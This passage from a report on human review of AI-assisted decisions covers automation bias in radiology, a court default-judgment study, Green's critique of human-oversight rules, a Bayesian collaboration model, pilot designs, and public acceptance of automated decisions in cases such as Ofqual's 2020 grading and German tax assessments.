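When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating in fewer than half of the cases. All three experience groups also departed from correct suggestions about a fifth of the time. In a set like this, the suggestions alone would have been right in 70% of cases. By this rough calculation, the very experienced radiologists were right about one percentage point more often than the suggestions, while the other two groups would have been right more often if they had accepted every suggestion.

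These figures can't be used directly as catch rates for a hospital. A radiologist who noticed a suggestion was wrong but chose another incorrect category counts as a failure here, and neighbouring categories on the scale can be hard to tell apart. The radiologists also saw a suggestion with every image, so the experiment can't show how many of the same mistakes they would have made without one.

In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's blood vessels in 20 scans, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI marked a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. For very experienced readers, the number was 19 of 30 both with and without AI.

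Experience therefore protected readers completely from false alarms in one study but only partly from wrong ratings in the other. Both studies are small, and the tasks differ. A false alarm points to a spot that the reader can inspect, but when the software overlooks something, the reader has to search the whole image to find it.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on an experiment that tracked where radiologists looked. When the AI wrongly indicated no cancer, the typical radiologist's detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. The radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. These gaze data are more direct evidence of reduced checking than the missed cancers alone, because a radiologist could also miss a cancer by studying it closely and then deferring to the AI.

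### Why reviewers miss rare errors

Reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, because people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

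Reviewers can also miss errors because they expect few of them. Suppose a mismatch between two dates in the file appears in 80% of wrong refusals and in 10% of correct ones. If half of all refusals are wrong, a refusal with a mismatch has an 89% chance of being wrong. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is 7%. A reviewer who investigates every mismatch will then find no error 93% of the time and may well stop checking them. That is a reasonable way to save effort, but it lets most of the wrong refusals through.

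A catch rate from an experiment may therefore overstate how often reviewers catch errors in everyday work. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used equal numbers of women with and without cancer, whereas radiologists in the Swedish screening trial found five or six cancers per 1,000 women.

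It also means better software can make review less effective. If an update cuts the share of wrong refunds from 4% to 1%, the shop can't assume its reviewers will still catch 60% of them. Sending reviewers only the riskier cases may help, since they will then see errors more often.

### An experiment in which help improved the review

Review with software sometimes goes well. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied debt cases in Los Angeles. If a person sued over a debt does not respond, the court can issue a default judgment for the company that sued, but somebody at the court still has to check that the claim meets the legal requirements.

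The existing review by people alone was poor. Court staff had about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. Worledge and colleagues examined 188 cases in which the court had granted a judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment. Another 10% contained inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected first.

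The researchers built an assistant with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. For each requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and links to the passages in the case file that support its answer. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, spending at most ten minutes on each. Each group ended up with 204 evaluations.

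With the assistant, average accuracy per requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to about 94%. Students also spent 12.8 seconds (25.9%) less on each requirement. Their confidence rose by 2.2 points on a scale of 0 to 100, but this increase could be due to chance.

The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time, so most of the improvement came from the software. The students added about one percentage point. They did better than the assistant on six of the seven requirements and worse on the seventh, but Worledge and colleagues did not show that this advantage was statistically significant. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students had avoided.

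The results look different for each type of error:

| Defect in the claim | Evaluations with the defect | Defects found without / with the assistant | Sound claims accepted without / with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should prevent a judgment | 11 | 73% / 82% | 82% / 91% |
| Should reduce the amount | 18 | 61% / 94% | 93% / 91% |
| Requires a corrected claim | 44 | 86% / 89% | 69% / 82% |

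For the most serious defects, the increase from 73% to 82% is one more case, nine instead of eight. Students improved most clearly at catching excessive amounts. The overall accuracy figure does not show that much of the remaining improvement came from students rejecting fewer sound claims, which helps the companies that sue rather than the people they sue.

The time limit may have exaggerated the benefit. If a student ran out of time, the website marked the remaining requirements as satisfied, so any defects in them counted as missed. This probably happened more often to students without the assistant, because they were slower. But court staff have even less time than the students had, and Worledge and colleagues suggest that the assistant might help them catch more defects than it did here.

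One plausible reason these reviewers did so much better than the radiologists is that checking a date against a highlighted passage takes less time than finding the date in 55 pages. Radiologists have no such shortcut for checking a suspicion rating. The students also used the assistant for only a few hours, and people may check less once they have used a tool for months.

### The case against relying on untested review

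Many rules treat a human reviewer as a safeguard without requiring evidence that the review works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and official guidelines. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that research supports none of these approaches, because people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong.

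He points out that reviewers can fail in ways other than trusting the system too much. US judges given defendants' risk scores often overrule recommendations to release people before trial, which increases detention. Several studies also found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. So a high override rate can be a sign of bad review.

Green's main concern is that officials assume review works, so the promise of a human check makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. He cites *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because the score is meant to improve sentencing and can't do so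 without changing some sentences.

Review also shifts blame to the person with the least control over the system. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the technology suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators. But the chief and the suppliers had put the system into use, and the chief had said it was wrong 96% of the time. The Los Angeles court could do the same by blaming an employee for missing a defect after giving them four minutes to check a dozen requirements.

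Green would keep people involved in decisions, but he proposes that an agency justify a system in writing before adopting it. The agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and present evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the report, and the agency could use the system only after approval. If the evidence were insufficient, the agency could not build the algorithm into its decisions.

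His claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too broad. He mentions a study of child protection staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and the students in the default-judgment experiment caught most of the assistant's mistakes. Much of his evidence concerns risk scores, which a reviewer can't check against a document. His proposal would also leave people subject to the existing process while an agency gathers evidence, and that process may be as bad as the one in Los Angeles.

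It is still reasonable to demand evidence, because results vary so much between tasks that an organisation can't infer from someone else's study that its own reviewers will catch errors. Green also makes an argument that doesn't depend on how many errors reviewers catch. If a system is unjust even when it is accurate, as critics say of predictive policing, better review only makes the system easier to defend.

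### What the reviewer knows and the software does not

A common argument for human review is that people have information the software lacks, such as what the housing association's employee learns from a phone call with a tenant. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, use a mathematical model to work out when such information makes a person assisted by the software better than the software alone.

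In the model, a person and an AI system both estimate an unknown quantity from pieces of evidence. Some pieces reach only the person, some only the AI, and some both. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, so all of the AI's evidence is new to the person when λ is 0 and none of it is when λ is 1.

Amin and colleagues assume that people treat the AI's answer as independent of their own evidence, and so count any evidence the two share twice. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. For example, a refund reviewer might read the delivery record, suspect a false claim, and become more certain because the software flags the claim too, even though the software relied on the same record.

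The strength of each source is its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. Let k be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, h that of the person's evidence and a that of the AI's evidence. The average squared error is then

- 1 / (k + h) for the person alone;
- 1 / (k + a) for the AI alone;
- 1 / T + 2λa / T² for the person with the AI, where T = k + h + a.

The term 2λa / T² is the price of the overlap. It disappears if the AI's evidence is entirely new to the person. With k = 1, h = 1 and an overlap of one quarter, the errors are as follows:

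| Precision of the AI's evidence (a) | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, counting shared evidence twice | Person with AI, combining the evidence perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.389 | 0.385 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.313 | 0.304 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.260 | 0.245 |

When the AI is about as good as the person, they do much better together than either does alone. When the AI's evidence is three times as precise as the person's, the AI does better alone, even though the person still has information it lacks. A person who combined the evidence perfectly would still do slightly better than the AI alone. In these examples, the AI starts to do better alone than with the person once its evidence is more than about 2.56 times as precise as the person's.

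The more the person's evidence overlaps with the AI's, the less useful the person is. If the person already knows more than half of the AI's evidence, a weak AI makes them perform worse than they would alone. When k = h = 1 and the overlap is above three quarters, the pair never does better than the better of the two working alone, however good the AI is.

Under the model, an approval step seems most valuable where the reviewer has a separate source of information, as the housing association's employee does but the shop's reviewer does not. Amin and colleagues treat the overlap between the reviewer's information and the AI's as stable only while the AI's sources stay the same. The employee's advantage may therefore not last, since the employee will have less to add if the association starts feeding call transcripts into its software.

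This result is theoretical, and Amin and colleagues have not yet measured overlap in real workplaces. Reviewers in the model also have an advantage over real ones, because they know exactly how reliable they and the AI are, and they never get tired or skip a file. The result counters Green's most sweeping claim by showing how review can help, but an organisation still has to find out whether review helps in practice.

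The method of Agarwal and colleagues assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the estimate they see. According to Amin and colleagues, that assumption usually fails when the person and the AI share evidence. An organisation that wants to use the method should therefore test it on its own cases.

### A pilot that compares three arrangements

An organisation can measure what its reviewers add by having the same cases decided by the software alone, by a person alone, and by a person who sees the software's proposal. It needs the software-only results to tell whether review improves anything, and the person-only results to tell whether the proposal causes people to miss errors.

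1. **Establish the right answers.** The organisation takes closed cases and asks qualified people to decide them independently, without seeing the software's proposal or the original outcome. Worledge and colleagues had three people assess each case and used the majority answer.
2. **Run the software on every case.** Nobody acts on the results, so the test affects no customers and creates no new automated decisions about them.
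3. **Divide the reviewers at random into two groups.** One group decides from the file alone, and the other also sees the proposal. Each case goes to someone in both groups. A small team can let the same people do both, with a gap in between so that they forget the cases. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues left six weeks.
4. **Copy the real working conditions.** Reviewers get the same records, the same time and the same number of cases as on a normal day. If they run out of time, the organisation records the case as unfinished rather than as an approval.
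5. **Score each type of error separately.** The organisation should also record how long reviewers took and which documents they opened.

The number of wrong proposals in the test matters more than the total number of cases. If 4% of proposals are wrong, 500 cases contain only 20 errors. A reviewer who catches 12 of them has a measured catch rate of 60%, but the true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. With 100 errors and the same measured rate, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. The shop can reach 100 by adding past errors to the sample, but reviewers may then catch a larger share than they normally would, because errors are more common than in real work.

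Suppose the shop tests 500 refunds, of which the software got 100 wrong. It then converts the results to its normal workload, in which 4% of 10,000 proposals are wrong:

| Who decides | Right decisions where the software was wrong (100 cases) | Right decisions where the software was right (400 cases) | Expected wrong decisions per 10,000 refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0 | 400 | 400 |
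| Person alone | 70 | 360 | 1,080 |
| Person who sees the proposal | 45 | 392 | 412 |

The reviewers catch 45% of the software's errors but also overturn 2% of its correct decisions. Because correct decisions are so much more common, the shop ends up with 12 more wrong decisions than it would have without review. On the earlier cost figures, reviewing all 10,000 refunds would lose the shop £3,600.

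People who decided alone got 70 of the 100 difficult cases right, so seeing the software's proposals seems to have led reviewers to get 25 more wrong. People alone would make far more mistakes on the other cases, so this result doesn't show that the shop would be better off without the software. The shop should look at what the reviewers did in those 25 cases. If they never opened the photograph, they checked less, but if they opened it and still agreed with the software, the proposal probably persuaded them.

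The shop should also count how many wrong answers match the software's. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with doctors in training, classed an answer as automation bias only if it repeated the AI's incorrect suggestion. In a refund case with only two possible outcomes, a reviewer who misses the software's error always repeats it. In a letter, however, a reviewer may replace the software's wrong balance with a different wrong one, which is an arithmetic mistake rather than excessive trust.

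Separating errors by who they harm can change the conclusion about how well review works. Suppose 50 of the 100 wrong proposals were to pay customers with false claims and 50 were to refuse customers with genuine ones. If reviewers caught 40 of the wrong payments and only 5 of the wrong refusals, the overall catch rate would be 45%, but they would have caught 80% of the errors that would cost the shop money and only 10% of those that would harm its customers.

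The shop should decide before the pilot what results would lead it to keep, change or drop the approval step. Otherwise it will be tempted to pick whichever figure supports the current arrangement. If the law requires a person to decide, that duty remains even after a poor result, but the organisation shouldn't count on the review to prevent harm.

Testing on closed cases puts some reviewers at a disadvantage. The housing association's employee can't phone a tenant about a letter that went out last year, so the test would leave out the information that makes the employee useful. The association can instead run the comparison on live cases, before any decision takes effect. One employee decides with the software's proposal and another without it, and both can call the tenant. A third person settles any disagreement. The association also has to check a random sample of the cases without disagreement,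 because the employees and the software may all have relied on the same wrong balance.

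## Judging whether people will accept decisions made without a person

An approval step that catches few errors may still be worth having if people would otherwise avoid the service. Survey answers are a poor guide to what people do, but many organisations assume people would avoid the service because surveys regularly find that most want a person involved in important decisions. It therefore helps to distinguish three kinds of evidence.

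| Evidence | What it can show about a deployment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | Which decisions people object to handing over, and how attitudes change | An answer costs nothing, and nobody gives up a loan or a job by giving it |
| Experiments with real stakes | What people choose when money or a job depends on the choice | The results come from one task and one group of people |
| Deployed systems | Whether a system survives objections, errors, lawsuits and bills | Several causes act at once, and people often can't go elsewhere |

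Some surveys include experiments in which researchers randomly vary the description of a system. These experiments can show which features change people's answers, but the answers remain hypothetical.

### What people say in surveys

Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed about 1,500 people in Switzerland in early 2022 and a new sample of about the same size in summer 2023. They weighted both samples to match the adult population. For seven decisions, including loans, job interviews and the release of prisoners, respondents rated how acceptable they would find it "if this decision was made by an AI system". A separate question read: "Please assess what would be the optimal way to make the following decisions." The answers to this second question, averaged over the seven decisions, were:

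| Best way to decide | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decides, but a person always checks and intervenes if necessary | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A person decides with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| A person alone | 18.0% | 25.5% |

The second survey followed the release of ChatGPT, which may explain why more people wanted no AI at all, though the data can't prove it. The figures are also more than three years old, and opinion can shift by seven percentage points in 17 months, so they are not a reliable guide to current opinion.

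Measured acceptance depends heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 only 6.7% thought AI alone was the best way to decide, but 31.5% rated a decision by AI as "rather" or "definitely" acceptable. People can accept an arrangement they consider second best. Some may also have assumed that a person would check the decision, which the question about acceptability did not rule out. An organisation that treats 6.7% as the share of people who would tolerate automation may therefore greatly underestimate acceptance.

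US survey results are similar to the Swiss ones. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, cite a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which most Americans opposed letting AI make final hiring decisions. About two thirds would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make them. Yet the paper also cites surveys of personnel managers in which the share of US organisations using AI for personnel tasks rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. This rise doesn't mean that applicants approve, because many can't tell which employers use AI and some need a job too badly to be choosy.

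Wang and colleagues also asked 1,919 US job seekers whether they considered AI hiring legitimate and whether they intended to apply to employers that use it. On a five-point scale, the average rating was 2.85 for legitimacy and 3.24 for intention to apply. People who doubted its legitimacy were less likely to say they would apply, but 7.8% of the sample rated its legitimacy below the midpoint and their intention to apply above it.

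Wanting human review doesn't predict refusing an automatic decision, mainly because surveys offer the review without a delay or any other drawback. The customer with the cracked kettle may well say that a person should decide on refunds, but may still take an automatic answer now over an employee's answer on Thursday. For a tenant facing eviction, having someone read the file is well worth a three-day wait. To predict whether people will accept automatic decisions, an organisation has to know what they would give up to have a person decide, and where else they could go.

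### Taking an algorithm's advice

Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm, especially after seeing it make mistakes. It can lead them to choose a human forecast over an algorithm's better one.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, looked for a way to reduce people's reluctance to use algorithms. In three studies, participants earned money for accurate forecasts and chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. As Wang and colleagues point out, this preference persisted even when the permitted changes were too small to improve the forecasts much, which suggests that people wanted some control but not necessarily a lot.

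Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested the same idea with a human alternative that was as good as the algorithm. In autumn 2021, 292 people, most of them students at ETH Zurich, used short profiles of US high school students to predict how each had done in a national maths test. They earned more for closer predictions. Before each block of five profiles, they chose between estimates from a statistical model and those from another person. The researchers told them that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. They had selected human estimates that were almost always within two percentiles of the model's.

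One group of 108 people delegated the prediction completely, so the estimate they received counted as their answer. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time. The other 184 people could adjust the estimate before submitting it, and they chose the algorithm 7 percentage points more often. Being able to adjust the estimate also made people more confident in their predictions (48 out of 100, compared with 41).

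The adjustments made the predictions worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles when people could make changes and 17.4 under full delegation. Participants changed 63% of the estimates, so they weren't simply approving whatever they saw. But they adjusted the estimates with the largest errors less often than the others (60%, compared with 64%) and by less (9.6 percentiles, compared with 11.3). They had no information beyond what the model used, and nobody told them how they were doing.

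The two experiments had different results on whether adjustment helps because participants had different alternatives to the algorithm. In the work of Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who turned down the algorithm relied on their own forecasts. In the Zurich experiment, they relied on an adviser who was just as good as the algorithm, so attracting more people to the algorithm could not improve accuracy, and the adjustments only reduced it.

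Suppose that letting people adjust an algorithm's output raises its share of choices from 66% to 73% and its average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. By a rough calculation, overall error then falls only if whatever people use instead of the algorithm is off by more than about 24 percentiles on average. A right to adjust may therefore be worth the added error if an employer's staff would otherwise ignore good software and guess, but it probably isn't if they would otherwise consult a competent colleague.

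Sele and Chugunova also found a gap between participants' opinions and their choices. Participants were asked how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The average answer was 75, and more than 30% answered 100. Yet most choices under full delegation had gone to an algorithm that no one could correct. Predicting a stranger's test score is less serious than the decisions in the question, so these results don't contradict each other. But they show that a person can want human oversight and still choose a system without it.

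All these participants used the advice themselves, and no one made a decision about them. Being able to adjust a forecast gives someone control over the result, but a customer gains no control when an employee has to approve their refund. The shop therefore can't use the 7 percentage points to estimate how many more customers would accept its automated refunds if it added a reviewer. The figure is better evidence about the reviewers, who may be more willing to work with the software if they can change what it proposes.

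### Choosing who decides about oneself

Fewer experiments have let people choose who makes a decision about them. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2022), participants were subject to decisions that redistributed money. More than 60% preferred an algorithm to a human as the decision maker, and fear of human bias didn't explain the preference. But afterwards they judged the humans' decisions more favourably than the algorithm's. Customers could similarly choose an organisation's automated service and then complain about the results.

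The best real-world evidence comes from a hiring experiment with 70,000 applicants. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* reports that applicants for customer service jobs were randomly assigned to an interview with a human, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Nearly four in five of those with a choice took the AI interview, perhaps because it was more convenient (eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*).

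That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that most applicants avoid employers that use AI, but it doesn't show that they would accept an automated rejection. Jabarian and Henkel explain in *Voice AI in Firms* that the software gathered information, while human recruiters evaluated every interview and made every hiring decision. Applicants who took the AI interview were 12% more likely to receive an offer, so it didn't harm their chances on average.

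An employer could drop an AI interview system because of its cost, even if nearly every applicant liked it. eWeek reports that technical problems disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews and that recruiters took about twice as long to review the notes from them.

### When people object more

How people judge an automated decision depends first of all on what is at stake. In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Waldman and Martin showed 294 Americans short descriptions of decisions made by a public authority's computer program. For each one, participants rated their agreement with the statement "This decision is legitimate" from −100 to +100. The descriptions varied at random in the type of decision, the data, the error rate and the oversight. Another 305 people rated similar decisions made by humans.

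People gave programs an average rating of about +2 for choosing which potholes to repair, −11 for decisions about health services and −13 for decisions about parole. Each additional ten percentage points of wrong decisions lowered a program's rating by 11 points and a human decision maker's by 15. On this measure, people judged human mistakes more harshly than a program's, which is the opposite of what algorithm aversion would predict.

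People also object more when a decision seems to call for judgement. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2018 US experiment in which participants found algorithms and human managers about equally fair at assigning and scheduling work. They found algorithms less fair at hiring and evaluating employees, because they thought a machine lacked intuition and found being evaluated by one dehumanising. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and Hossain, 2026) reports a similar concern. Its participants preferred human decisions in three of four high-stakes scenarios and valued a person's ability to consider context and things that can't be quantified.

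The German law on administrative decisions makes almost the same distinction when it reserves discretionary decisions for officials. But the distinction can be unclear in practice. For example, a customer may see the refund for the kettle as a simple application of the shop's rules until the software suggests that the customer is lying.

In the six experiments of *For Me or Against Me?*, people also considered a decision fairer when it went in their favour, whether AI or a human had made it. When it went against them, they thought it was fairer coming from AI, because they saw AI as unemotional. That difference shrank when the researchers drew attention to the biases of AI. A rejected applicant may therefore take a decision by AI less personally, though perhaps not after learning that the system is biased.

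Kern, Gerdon and colleagues (2022), in *Humans versus machines*, varied how much of a decision was left to a human. Their panel of 3,930 people was drawn at random from the German population, a much better sample than most studies in this field have. Each person read four scenarios, one each about a bank, an employer, early release from prison and an employment agency. In some versions, software decided alone. In others, an employee made the final decision, either on the software's recommendation or with information from a computer program. The researchers asked, "How fair do you find it is to make a decision in this way?"

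On average, respondents found decisions made by a person after a software recommendation as fair as mainly human decisions, and both fairer than decisions made by software alone. The gap was especially wide for hiring and prison release. Respondents also tended to find it fairer to use such systems to offer someone a job or to support unemployed people than to dismiss someone or cut their payments.

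These studies measured the opinions of observers. Kern and colleagues deliberately gave respondents no role in the decision, and the people who rated parole decisions for Waldman and Martin were not prisoners. Observers' views still matter to a public authority, which needs the consent of voters as well as the people it makes decisions about. They are weaker evidence of whether a bank's customers would leave.

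### Exam grades and tax assessments

In 2020 the British government cancelled England's school exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked schools to predict each pupil's grade in every subject and to rank the pupils. Ministers wanted national results to stay close to those of earlier years, and the teachers' predictions were much too generous for that, so Ofqual used a statistical model. For larger classes, the model ignored the predicted grades. It calculated a set of grades from the school's past results and its pupils' earlier attainment, then assigned them in the order of the ranking. Very small classes kept their teachers' predictions, which favoured private schools, where such classes are more common.

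When the A-level results came out on 13 August, about 39% of the grades were lower than the teachers had predicted. A brilliant pupil at a school that had never produced top grades had little chance of getting one. Pupils protested outside the education ministry. Appeals had to go through the school and could not challenge the teachers' ranking. Ofqual published new rules for appeals based on mock exams, then withdrew them within hours. On 17 August the government and Ofqual abandoned this approach, and pupils received the teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher.

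Public rejection was the immediate reason for abandoning the grading model. Pupils had threatened legal action, but no court had ruled, and cost was not a reason. It is less clear whether the public objected to the lack of a person's judgement or to the low grades, because the switch to teachers' grades changed both. It raised the share of top A-level grades from about 28% to about 38%, so the protests don't show whether pupils would have accepted equally low grades from a teacher.

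An approval step probably wouldn't have saved the system either. People were already involved, since teachers had ranked every pupil. If a reviewer had approved each grade but still had to keep national results at the usual level, about as many pupils would have been disappointed. The pupils lacked someone who could look at their work and change the grade.

Since January 2017, the German Fiscal Code has allowed tax offices to assess income tax entirely by machine when a case gives no reason for an official to look at it. A risk management system picks out the cases that need an official, and the law requires the offices to send officials a random sample as well. Taxpayers can also get an official to look at their case by writing in a free-text field on the return. They have a month to object to the assessment, free of charge, and the office must then reconsider it.

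The system has stayed in use for almost ten years, which shows that an authority can automate decisions with serious legal effects without provoking the kind of protest that ended the exam model. This does not prove that taxpayers like the system, since they can't choose another tax office and many may not know that no one read their return.

Several differences could explain this. A tax assessment applies fixed rules to facts that the taxpayer mostly supplied, and the taxpayer can check the sum. One person's refund doesn't reduce anybody else's, whereas the exam model could give only a limited number of top grades. Taxpayers can also reach an official before and after the decision. We can't tell from two cases which of these differences mattered most.

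Other systems have ended for reasons that have little to do with acceptance. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI, a Dutch system for flagging possible welfare fraud, violated the right to private life, even though SyRI only flagged people for human investigators. In Australia, an automated scheme known as Robodebt demanded money from welfare recipients after spreading their annual income evenly over the year, which produced false debts for people whose income varied. The government conceded in court in 2019 that such a debt had no legal basis, and later agreed to refund about A$720 million. The public had been angry about the scheme for years, but it would have had to end even if it had been popular, because its calculations were unlawful.

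An organisation should find out why a system failed before citing it as proof that the public demands human approval. A reviewer who checked the payslips might have stopped many of the false Australian debts. That would support using review to catch errors, whether or not the public had noticed them.

### What a reviewer adds to acceptance

The hiring study by Wang and colleagues is the most useful test of whether adding a human reviewer wins acceptance, because it compares the reviewer with the alternatives. Each job seeker chose eight times between two hypothetical hiring systems whose features varied at random. The figures below show how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that a job seeker would choose a system.

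| Feature | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests, a person decides | 28.7 |
| AI screens applicants first, a person decides among the rest | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A person reviews the case again after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

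The first two rows compare a human decision with a decision by AI alone. On average, putting a person in charge was worth about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two thirds. This supports using a reviewer, but Wang and colleagues mention a lending study in which adding a human supervisor did not affect how fair people found the process. They suggest that people care more about who decides than about who supervises.

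In the second row, software screens the applications first and nobody reviews the ones it rejects. This arrangement still achieved about 90% of the effect of having a person decide on every applicant, and the preference for having a person decide on everyone did not grow when the software made more errors. An employer could therefore gain nearly all the goodwill while giving no protection to applicants the software rejects, which should worry anyone who wants human approval both to win acceptance and to protect people.

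Waldman and Martin similarly found that saying only that the organisation had hired a professional to oversee the decision raised its legitimacy rating by 11 points, compared with telling citizens that a program decides. Ten percentage points fewer errors would have raised the rating by about as much. Respondents rewarded the presence of an overseer even though the stated error rate was the same with and without one, and nothing in the description suggested that the overseer had corrected anything. The benefit was largest for parole, at 19 points, and too small to distinguish from chance for potholes.

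#### If people learn that the review is nominal

None of these experiments told participants how often the reviewer disagreed with the software, so they can't show whether the gain would persist if participants knew. In practice, reviewers may rarely disagree. Staff who use RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, agree with it 96.8% of the time, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. Only 18% of its predictions that a prisoner will reoffend are correct. A prisoner who is told, truthfully, that a person decides on every assessment might see the process differently after hearing both figures.

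Older research on fairness gives a reason to expect part of the gain to remain. In a 1990 experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, people judged a procedure fairer if they could state their views, even after the decision had been made, and fairer still if they could do so beforehand. Being heard seems to have some value in itself. However, those participants did get to speak, whereas a customer whose case an employee approves in four seconds is only told that someone looked at it.

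Such a claim is also legally risky if the review is nominal, as Uber found in Amsterdam and as employers may find under California's SB 947.

#### Appeals and explanations

In the hiring study, the right to a second look by a person had a little over half the effect of human involvement, and an explanation had a little under half. If these effects add up, offering both would match the effect of human involvement, but the study did not test that combination directly against a human decision. Participants also imagined appeals that required no time or effort from them. Wang and colleagues cite research on rejected borrowers, who cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out.

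Explanations may help even more in public administration. Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested different kinds of reasons in three types of public decision with 4,250 participants. Giving reasons made both human and automated decisions seem fairer, and reasons that were specific enough to the person's case largely closed the gap in perceived fairness. For the housing association, that would mean telling the tenant which payments it counted and which one is missing. A standard paragraph about its arrears policy would probably help much less.

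An explanation, like a nominal reviewer, can make people more likely to accept a wrong decision. But an explanation does give the recipient something to check. A tenant who sees that last week's payment is missing can point this out in an appeal, and someone at the association can then correct the balance.

Appeals are also much cheaper than approval. Suppose the shop's reviewers catch only 20% of errors, so that reviewing all 10,000 refunds loses it £23,600. If each customer it keeps is worth £40, the shop must keep 590 customers who would otherwise have left to break even. Now suppose the shop releases every decision automatically and offers a second look by an employee. If 500 customers ask for one, and each takes 20 minutes and costs £6, the shop pays £3,000 and has to keep only 75 such customers. It will also correct some of its mistakes, because customers who appeal often send evidence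 that the software never had.

Appeals, like any review that starts with a complaint, miss people who stay silent, and some people can't manage the process. An appeal also comes too late for an eviction notice, so a person needs to approve the notice before it goes out, whatever the tenants think of automation.

#### Measuring the effect on uptake

An organisation that wants to add a reviewer only to increase uptake can first test whether a reviewer has that effect. The shop could divide customers at random into three groups. The first would get automatic decisions, the second would get automatic decisions with a specific explanation and a simple way to reach an employee, and the third would get decisions that an employee has approved. The shop would tell each group truthfully how it decides and how long the answer will take. It cannot use the automatic groups where the law requires a person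 to decide.

The shop should then count how many customers complete the refund request, ask for a person, complain, and buy again within six months. It should compare customers whose requests it refused separately, since people who get their money back are likely to be content with almost any procedure. Asking customers whether the process was fair can help explain the results, but their answers shouldn't be the deciding evidence.

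Such a test needs many customers. If 80% of them normally buy again, the shop needs about 900 in each group to have a good chance of detecting an increase to 85%, and about 6,000 to detect an increase to 82%. A small organisation may not be able to measure the effect, and would do better to offer explanations and appeals first and see whether people still stay away.

If people have no choice about using a system, a public authority can judge acceptance by how many object, how many ask for an official and how many objections succeed, because uptake won't show it. The authority can also publish the method and try it on past cases with the people it will affect before anything depends on the results. If Ofqual had shown schools the grades that its model would have given the previous year's pupils, the anger might have come early enough for Ofqual to act on it.

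## Setting up the review and checking that it works

An organisation that relies on an approval step to catch errors has to decide who reviews, what they see and when, how long they have, what they may do, and what to record. A poor choice on any of these can let errors through even if the reviewer is competent and careful.

### Who reviews

The right reviewer depends on what the review is for. In an opinion piece for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim suggest someone who knows the subject if the aim is accuracy, and someone who knows the rules if the aim is legal compliance. For a customer service chatbot, they would choose experienced service staff with the authority to intervene in decisions such as refunds.

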